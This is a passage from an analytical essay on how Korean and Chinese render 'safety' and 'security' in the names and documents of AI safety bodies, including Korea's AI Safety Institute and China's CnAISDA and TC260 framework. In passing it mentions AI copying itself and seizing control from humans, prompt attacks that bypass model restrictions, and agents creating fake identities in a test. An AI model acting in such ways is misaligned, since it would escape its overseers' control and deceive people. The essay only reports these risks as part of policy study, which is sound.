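Korean usage does not always follow this division. South Korea's National Security Act, the 1948 law against what it calls anti-state activities, is the *Gukga Boanbeop*, which uses *boan* where the English name suggests *anbo*. Safety (*anjeon*) is easy to distinguish from the other two. Yu (2026), in *미 정부 AI 안전 수장, 오픈AI 이사회 합류*, a news report on the researcher Paul Christiano, uses all three words within a few lines. Christiano had led tests of models for *gukga anbo* (national security) at the American centre and was joining OpenAI's Safety and Security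 Committee, in Korean the *Anjeon Boan Wiwonhoe*.

Officials also write *boan* (security) and *anjeon* (safety) together when they mean both. Kim Don-jeong's July 2026 slides for a Korea University institute, for example, list "digital *boan*/*anjeon*" as a single item among the government's AI policies. But Korean AI policy more often pairs *anjeon* with *sinroe* (trust). The AI Basic Act, the country's main law on AI, has an article on certifying the safety and trustworthiness of AI, and the national AI committee has had a subcommittee for safety and trust. Pairing safety with security is less of a habit in Korean AI policy than in English.

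### Two possible names for the British institute

"The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" has two natural Korean versions, and the change is visible in both.

| Word for "Security" | Korean version | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *boan* | AI안전연구소는 이제 AI보안연구소이다 | The institute now protects computers and data |
| *anbo* | AI안전연구소는 이제 AI안보연구소이다 | The institute now works on threats to the nation |

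The *anbo* version changes only one syllable of the old name, *jeon* to *bo*, but it changes the subject considerably. *Anbo* suits the chemical and biological weapons on Peter Kyle's list but makes fraud seem out of place. *Boan* suits cyber-attacks but is an odd word for biological weapons. Koreans would normally describe protecting children from sexual abuse as a matter of *chian*, public order. The English word "security" covers all of these, so a Korean translator has to decide which part of Kyle's announcement mattered most, although Kyle did not.

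Korean writers can avoid the choice by keeping the old label. In June 2026, sixteen months after the British renaming, Park (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, referred to the American, British and Japanese bodies together as *AI anjeon yeonguso*, "AI safety institutes". Yoo, Noh and colleagues at a South Korean software policy institute had used the same words for the same three bodies before the renaming. By 2026 the label no longer matched the official name of the British or American body, but readers could still tell from it what kind of organisation was meant.

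This is weak evidence about translation, since the label names a type of institute, much as "AI safety institute" does in English. Some Koreans did know the British institute's new name. In May 2026 the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank, held an event with the British institute in Seoul. KDI's English account, *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), uses both "UK AI Security Institute" and "Korea AI Safety Institute". These Korean reports do not use *boan* or *anbo* in the British institute's name, so they do not show which one a Korean official would use in a formal translation.

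The American name of June 2025 was easier to translate. Yu translates Center for AI Standards and Innovation as *AI Pyojun Hyeoksin Senteo*, with the same nouns in the same order. But the headline calls Christiano the US government's head of AI *anjeon*, fifteen months after "Safety" disappeared from the centre's name.

### An institute and a research institute

South Korea announced its institute in May 2024 at the AI summit in Seoul. According to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, told reporters that an "AI Safety Institute" would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory based in Daejeon. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

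The Asia Business Daily reported that the institute started with eight people from ETRI and planned to grow to 18 by January and eventually to about 30, while the British institute had about 130. The director, Kim Myung-joo, promised that the institute would cooperate with companies and not regulate them. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium around it.

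The institute's Korean name is *Ingong Jineung Anjeon Yeonguso* (인공지능안전연구소), which the OECD's policy catalogue lists as the original name. *Ingong jineung* means "artificial intelligence", and Koreans often shorten it to "AI", as English speakers do. The official English name is "AI Safety Institute", usually with "Korea" in front.

Many English texts use "AI Safety Research Institute" instead, because *yeonguso* literally means "research institute". That meaning fits, since the institute belongs to a research laboratory and has a research section.

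The longer form is common among both careful and hurried translators. The think tank ITIF uses it, as does CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a page introducing a translation of the AI Basic Act. The Asia Business Daily, which used AI translation for its report on the opening, even applied it to the British body and to the "International AI Safety Research Institute Network". The Korea AI Safety Institute itself uses both forms on its English home page, with "AI Safety Institute" in the heading and "AI Safety Research Institute" in the description.

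All these translators agree on "Safety". The English variants of the German and French institutes' names differed in the same noun that Britain changed when it renamed its institute, while the Korean variants differ only in what kind of institute they describe. It probably helps that Korean has a separate word for safety, since a translator who sees *anjeon* in a name has little reason to consider "Security". Reports on an agreement with OpenAI later showed that this does not guarantee the translation "Safety".

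### Hackers and deepfakes under *anjeon*

The institute has always dealt with deliberate harm, so *anjeon* in its name covers more than what engineers mean by "safety". When the institute opened, the Asia Business Daily listed the risks facing AI in three groups.

| Group | Examples given at the opening |
| --- | --- |
| Technical limits | Malfunctions, false statements by AI (hallucinations), bias |
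| Loss of control | Autonomous replication, AI weapon systems, superintelligence |
| Human misuse | Harmful information, hacking, deepfakes |

Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported from the ceremony that the science ministry described the institute's purpose in the same three terms. The grouping was already familiar in South Korea. Yoo and colleagues also begin with the inaccuracy and opacity of AI models, then discuss deepfakes and cyberattacks, and end with experts' fears that people could lose control of AI.

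This list puts hacking under safety, but three months later Kyle cited it as a reason to put "security" in the British institute's name. The Korean examples include bias, which the British institute was about to drop, but not chemical and biological weapons, which Kyle named first. Deepfakes partly concern both institutes, because many people who make them want to deceive or humiliate someone. Kim Myung-joo said that the next year's budget already included money for countering deepfakes and that the Korean institute would carry out safety evaluations on them.

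The institute also has a task that a Korean would describe with *anbo*. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* commits the institute to collecting information on AI risks "from a national security perspective" and looking for weaknesses that AI creates in the country's infrastructure. The same page includes assessing AI's effects on employment and the environment, which few people would call safety or security. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*, its staff chart, puts national security under the section for policy and international collaboration, next to work with foreign institutes. The English names of the three specialist sections all include "Safety", and none includes "Security".

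The Korea AI Safety Institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, suggests how safety and security mix in its daily work. The institute asks for people who have developed safety-critical software, for example for nuclear systems or health care, and for people with experience of "security attacks", meaning attempts to use prompts to bypass a model's restrictions. The software developers would have dealt mainly with accidents and the others with deliberate attacks, though the attackers may well have been colleagues hired to find weak points.

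At the Seoul event in May 2026, Kim was still combining these subjects, announcing a Korean edition of the *International AI Safety Report* with 26 domestic cases that included both misuse and ways of reducing hallucinations. So *anjeon* in the institute's name is wider than the dictionary meaning, just as "Safety" was in the first British name. Although South Korea's three words make a narrower name possible, the founders did not give the institute a narrower job.

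### What a change of name would require

The institute opened a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, its legal basis, on 26 December 2024. That day, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) described the institute as part of the system the Act would establish. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

A bilingual version of the amended Act, listed under the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), gives the heading of Article 12 in Korean as *Ingong Jineung Anjeon Yeonguso* and in English as "AI Safety Institute". According to ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the article makes the institute responsible for analysing risks, developing standards and technologies for safety evaluation, and cooperating with other countries on AI safety. OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as a specialised body that protects people's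 lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, a description broad enough to cover both accidents and crime.

The government sets the more detailed rules on how the institute works, and its draft enforcement decree covered the institute's designation and operation, according to Digital Policy Alert. But the name is in the Act itself, so the National Assembly would have to amend the Act to replace *anjeon* there with *boan* or *anbo*. A minister could not change it with a speech and a press release, the way Kyle did in Munich.

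In practice, the government can start using a new name before the law is amended, as it did with another body in the same chapter of the Act. Article 7 of the original Act, in the version of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025), refers to a National Artificial Intelligence Committee. In September 2025 the government expanded that committee by presidential decree and added "Strategy" to its name. The amended Act, promulgated on 20 January 2026, uses the new name in Article 7.

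Article 12 kept *anjeon* in that version. Eleven months after the British renaming, the legislators updated the committee's name in the Act but left the institute's unchanged. They may have seen no reason to discuss it. The government had already renamed the committee, and the Act recorded that change, but nobody in Seoul had renamed the institute.

The English name is easier to change, because only the Korean text has legal force. Translations of the Act already vary a good deal. The bilingual version has "learning data" where the separate English version by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has "training data". Both call the committee a "Presidential Council", but *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, does not use that title. Officials could put "AI Security Institute" on the website and in the next translation without asking the Assembly. Unlike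 Canada's names, though, the English and Korean names would then no longer match, because the Korean name would still use *anjeon*.

*Anbo* would also be awkward for a legal reason. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* notes that Article 4 of the Act exempts AI developed and used only for defence or national security, so an institute for AI *anbo* would be named after the field that the law excludes. Its work would not contradict the exemption, which covers AI that the state uses to protect itself, because the institute studies AI as a danger to the country. But the name could reasonably confuse a company trying to find out which rules apply to its product.

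The name has not changed in either language. DLA Piper's guide, which covers amendments up to July 2026, and the institute's own website both use "AI Safety Institute". *Korea has no plans to follow US push to replace term AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a science ministry official also ruled out following the next American change of vocabulary, which would have replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in government documents. That change would have required extensive rewriting, since *ingong jineung* is in the title of the Act and in most of its headings.

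### The "AI security alliance" with OpenAI

On 17 June 2026 the institute and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding at ETRI's office in Seoul. They agreed to share methods and standard tests for judging models in high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for evaluations that take account of Korean language and society. They also agreed to work towards an evaluation framework that other countries could use.

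English-speaking readers heard of this as a security deal. A story by the news agency Yonhap was published across Asia under headlines such as IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) and Bernama's *S. Korea Becomes 4th Country To Forge AI Security Alliance With OpenAI* (2026). But the Korean signatory was the safety institute, a fact included in the same story.

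Park's Korean report uses either *anjeon* or *anjeonseong* (the property of being safe) throughout. It agrees with MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026), an English summary of the science ministry's statement. Comparing the reports shows where "security" came in.

| Subject | Park, in Korean | MLex, from the ministry's statement | Yonhap's story, as IANS carried it |
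| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agreement | Cooperation on AI *anjeon* | Cooperation on AI safety | "AI security alliance" |
| The international framework | Framework for evaluating AI *anjeon* | No separate label | Framework "to evaluate AI security" |
| The evaluations for South Korea | Evaluation system reflecting Korean language and context | Safety evaluation | "AI safety assessment framework" |
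| Earlier foreign partners | *AI anjeon yeonguso* | Not mentioned | "AI security labs" |

The English story used "security" for the international framework and "safety" for the Korean one, in consecutive sentences. The two frameworks concern the same kind of work, so the writer evidently treated the nouns as synonyms. "AI security labs" reasonably described the British institute, whose name contains "Security". It was wrong for the Japanese one, and the American centre's name at the time had neither word.

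An earlier agreement may have encouraged the mistake, since a journalist who remembered it could easily have reused its vocabulary. In May the science ministry had joined GTAC, an OpenAI programme that gives governments access to its latest models. That deal did concern security threats, though it also mentioned safety and trust. Asia Business Daily headlined one report *Ministry of Science and ICT Teams Up with OpenAI on Security Response*, and its *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC* called the two sides partners for AI security.

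Park's Korean headline in June presented the difference between the deals as the news. It says that OpenAI, after *boan* (security), is now strengthening its cooperation with South Korea on *anjeon* (safety), with quotation marks around *anjeon*. English has a word for each, but the agency's English translation lost the distinction, so its readers saw a second security agreement within a month.

Describing the agreement's content as "security" has some basis, since the high-risk fields could include cyberattacks or biological weapons and the institute's remit covers misuse. But the headline about a security alliance would fit a similar agreement better, the one Japan's institute signed with OpenAI on 29 May. That agreement names cybersecurity separately from safety evaluation, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026). Neither Park nor MLex mentions cybersecurity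 as a subject of the Korean agreement.

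## China: anquan and the choice of an English name

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, as in seat belts and factories, or security, as in protection from hackers, spies and threats to the state. The Chinese name of the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes could therefore refer to safety, security or both. Its founders used "Safety" in the English name and launched the organisation in Paris on 11 February 2025. Three days later, Peter Kyle removed that word from the British institute's name.

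### One word and its compounds

*Anquan* can be a noun or an adjective, so it translates "safe" and "secure" as well as "safety" and "security". As in German and Spanish, writers usually narrow its meaning by adding another word.

| Chinese term | In Chinese script | Usual English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *anquan shengchan* | 安全生产 | Workplace safety (literally "safe production") |
| *shipin anquan* | 食品安全 | Food safety |
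| *liangshi anquan* | 粮食安全 | Food security (literally "grain security") |
| *wangluo anquan* | 网络安全 | Cybersecurity (literally "network security") |
| *neirong anquan* | 内容安全 | Content security |
| *guojia anquan* | 国家安全 | National security |

Chinese distinguishes food safety problems, such as contaminated meat, from food security problems, such as a failed harvest, by changing the word for food. Spanish *seguridad alimentaria* can refer to either.

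*Neirong anquan* ("content security") is harder to put into English. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the term as making sure that AI output does not undermine the information environment the Communist Party manages. If a chatbot answers a question on a banned subject, an English-speaking engineer would hardly call that a failure of safety or security, since nobody has attacked the chatbot and nobody is injured.

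When no added word narrows the meaning of *anquan*, readers rely on context. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) is a university notice about a meeting of AI scientists in London. It uses *anquan* for "safe" in the name of one organiser, the Safe AI Forum, for "safety" in the name of the meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and for "security" in "national security", in a warning about cyberattacks.

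Chinese also has a narrower noun, *anbao* (安保), for guarding people and places. It shares its characters with Korean *anbo*, but the Chinese word suggests stadium guards more than threats to the nation. Nuclear specialists use it to distinguish nuclear security (*he anbao*) from nuclear safety (*he anquan*). Writers on AI policy generally use *anquan* for both safety and security, although *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* finds two distinct senses in the word.

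### The British institute keeps its Chinese name

In Chinese, "The AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute" becomes 人工智能安全研究所现在是人工智能安全研究所 (*rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo xianzai shi rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*). The two names are identical, as they are in German and Spanish. Translating "security" as *anbao* would distinguish them, but the new British name would then suggest a school that trains guards.

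Chinese state media use the ambiguous name. Xinhua, the state news agency, called the institute *Yingguo rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo* (*Yingguo* means Britain) in a report from London on 5 August 2026 about the British test in which AI agents created fake identities. In the same sentence, it described the test as one of *wangluo anquan*, adding a word that limits *anquan* to computers. A Xinhua report from October uses the same name for the institute. The technology outlet Zhidongxi shortened it in July to *Yingguo AI anquan yanjiusuo* and added the abbreviation AISI.

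This is also the literal translation of the institute's first name, so a Chinese reader who had known the institute since 2023 could not tell from the wording in 2026 that anything had changed.

### From "Development and Safety Research Network" to "Safety and Development Association"

The Chinese body's home name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络. Its usual English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA.

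| Chinese | Literal meaning | In the English name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Zhongguo* | China | "China" |
| *rengong zhineng* | Artificial intelligence | "AI" |
| *fazhan* | Development | "Development", moved to second place |
| *yu* | And | "and" |
| *anquan* | Safety or security | "Safety", moved to first place |
| *yanjiu* | Research | Left out |
| *wangluo* | Network | "Association" |

The order of "development" and "security" matters in Chinese politics. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a Stanford project's analysis published just before the launch, describes the balance between the two as one of Xi Jinping's core messages. The usual Chinese phrase puts development first, and so does the institute's Chinese name. The English name puts "Safety" first, which makes the body look more like the foreign institutes it would deal with. Its web address,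 cnaisi.cn, also resembles their abbreviation, AISI. An official list of events at the Paris summit presented it as the Chinese equivalent of "the AI Safety Institute".

"Association" is the least accurate word in the name. It is usually *xiehui* in Chinese, which suggests an organisation with a membership register and a chair. DigiChina found that the body was a consortium of existing institutions, with no clear sign that it was a government office, so "Network" would have been more accurate. The founders may have chosen "Association" because another website had used the same Chinese name since September 2024, with the English name "China AI Development and Safety Network". They do not seem to have explained any of the differences between the Chinese and English names.

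Even people close to the body varied its English name. Its contact address is at Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose governance institute reported on the launch in Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The headline puts "Development" before "Safety", but the closing paragraph reverses them. The writer also thanks "network member institutions", reflecting the Chinese *wangluo* (network). Singer and colleagues report that a slide shown at the United Nations in September 2024 used the literal translation, "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". A year later, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on Chinese technology policy, used "China AI Safety and Development Network".

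These writers varied the word order, kept or dropped "Research", and chose between "Network" and "Association", but all of them used "Safety". The founders and translators of Germany's institute settled on both "Safety" and "Security". None of the writers here tried "Security", although *anquan* allows it and Xi's phrase is usually translated with "security". The best explanation is probably that the body wanted to meet AI safety institutes and so needed to use their word. When it launched, the British and American institutes still had "Safety" in their names.

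The body did not make the same choice in the rest of its English. On its first website, it promised to represent China in dialogue with "AI security research institutions around the world", meaning the same foreign institutes.

### Eight members and a role abroad

CnAISDA brings together eight universities, laboratories and state research bodies:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
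- two bodies linked to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation

Its website listed the same eight in February 2025, as did a Tsinghua account of July 2026, the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The list leaves out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal institute whose name is closer to those of the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues think the government used a network to avoid choosing among several groups that wanted to be China's institute. They were most surprised by the inclusion of CCID, which had little to do with AI and may be there to represent the "development"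 in the name.

CnAISDA describes itself as a platform for dialogue between China and AI safety research institutions elsewhere. Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that it had few domestic tasks and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test models. Members including CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy had tested models both for output that China considers harmful to its image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. *Anquan* covers both kinds of test, whereas in English the first would count as content control and the second as safety or security.

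By July 2026 CnAISDA was also promising to advance research on safety evaluation. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, it organised a closed workshop on AI safety and critical infrastructure for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and South Korea. Geopolitechs had expected WAIO, a new international organisation backed by China, to replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety. Ten months after that forecast, CnAISDA was still presenting itself as China's representative under the same English name, which Kyle's renaming of the British institute had not visibly affected.

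### One framework, two English titles

China's most detailed public list of AI risks has *anquan* in its title too. TC260, a national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued the *Rengong zhineng anquan zhili kuangjia* on 9 September 2024 and supplied its own English text, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. The non-binding framework pairs risks, from biased training data to weapons, with technical measures against them.

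Others translated the title differently from the start. The state news agency Xinhua used "security" where the committee has "safety" in its English report, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The state-run newspaper China Daily did the same two days later in *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024), and so did the American law firm Haynes Boone in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The adjectives differ too. The committee wants AI that is "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent", while China Daily describes the aim as a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem. Someone searching English sources could easily mistake the two translations for two policies.

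The committee kept "Safety" in the English title of the revised version of 15 September 2025. It issued the Chinese and English texts together, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note by SESEC, a European standards project in China. This time China Daily used the official title, in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), above a link to its older story about a "security governance framework".

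Translators outside China have explained their choices more openly. Sheehan and Singer's (2025) analysis of the revised version, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, warns in a note that *anquan* can blur extreme risks together with a much wider range of Chinese concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. They write that they use "safety" because the official English does so throughout.

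The official English of the first version is less consistent. It has a heading "Safety and security risks", and its chapter on "safety risks" includes a passage on "economic and social security risks". That passage is about faulty AI in areas such as self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and finance, though an English reader might take "social security" to mean pensions.

In another case, a foreign translator changed the Chinese authors' choice of English word. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, came with an English title that included "basic security requirements". CSET, the Georgetown research centre, changed this to "Basic Safety Requirements" in its May 2026 translation. Its translator's note explains that the authors mainly discuss preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, as opposed to deliberate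 abuse or sabotage.

"Safety" is defensible here under the engineers' definition, because a model that repeats forbidden material by mistake does so unintentionally. But few English readers would guess from the title that the rules have much to do with what people may read. The standard is primarily for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must check a source before collecting training data from it, and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

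### "Development and security" or "development and safety"

The first principle in the 2024 framework shows how much can depend on the translator. In Chinese, the principle is to give equal emphasis to *fazhan* and *anquan*, which also appear in CnAISDA's Chinese name.

| English version | What a reader is likely to think China proposes |
| --- | --- |
| "Equal emphasis on development and security" (official) | Economic growth and the protection of the state both matter, and AI has to serve both |
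| "Equal emphasis on development and safety" | Developers should work as hard on preventing harm as on building better models |

A reader who sees only the official version could dismiss the principle as a statement about state power, while one who sees the alternative could take it for a promise that a laboratory in London or San Francisco might make.

"Security" is the better choice here because the principle opens with a commitment to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula Xi has used in diplomacy since 2014. But two lines later the committee turns to preventing "AI safety risks", where the Chinese word is again *anquan*, so what reads as one concern in Chinese becomes two in English. Singer and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "safety/security" when they describe a similar phrase in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. That wording works in a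 study but would look odd in a title.

### What does *anquan* mean in Chinese AI policy?

Analysts disagree about which meaning of *anquan* matters most to Chinese officials. Some think that in AI policy it mainly means state security and control of content, while others see growing concern about accidents and AI that escapes human control. Few specialists hold either view without qualification, and Sheehan and Singer provide evidence for both.

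The case for reading "anquan" as state security rests largely on binding rules. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulation, with privacy, discrimination and jobs in a supporting role, and they expect this to continue. The generative AI standard, in effect since November 2025, fits that account, as does much of the framework's first version. TC260 includes threats to "ideological security" among the risks of AI-generated content. It also treats other countries' export restrictions on chips and software as a risk, though English speakers would rarely call a shortage of imported chips an AI safety problem.

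People who see a change point to the framework's later parts and to its revision. The committee had already warned in 2024 that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control from humans. In 2025 it put human control at the top of a new list of principles for trustworthy AI and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also wrote in more detail about terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the revision had brought existential risks into policy considerations. SESEC reports a new five-level risk scale, with "extremely serious" as the highest level.

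The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from scientists. At the Shanghai workshop Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main categories of risk from advanced AI. Colleagues presented work on safety benchmarks and a model for grading developers' safety capability. Yao had also joined the London meeting in April, where participants warned that attackers with limited skills might have some of the hacking methods that states use within a year. Much of this is security by Kyle's definition. Analysts who cite it as a sign that China is taking "AI safety" more seriously are using the term in its older, wider English sense.

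The evidence on content control carries more weight because such control is required by law, whereas the passages on loss of control are guidance, and Yao and the others only advise the government. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, argues that CnAISDA faces obstacles in turning its experts' ambition into influence. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA largely to gain a place in international discussions.

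But such guidance can quickly become binding in China. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year. Ten days after the revision, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer also think the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, partly because the authorities released it during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. If they are right, the warnings about loss of control are more than diplomacy, and the English title is weak evidence of how officials understand the Chinese one.

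A rule requiring Chinese developers to test their models for loss of control would be much stronger evidence of a change. It would still not settle the meaning of *anquan* because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would also have escaped the party's control.
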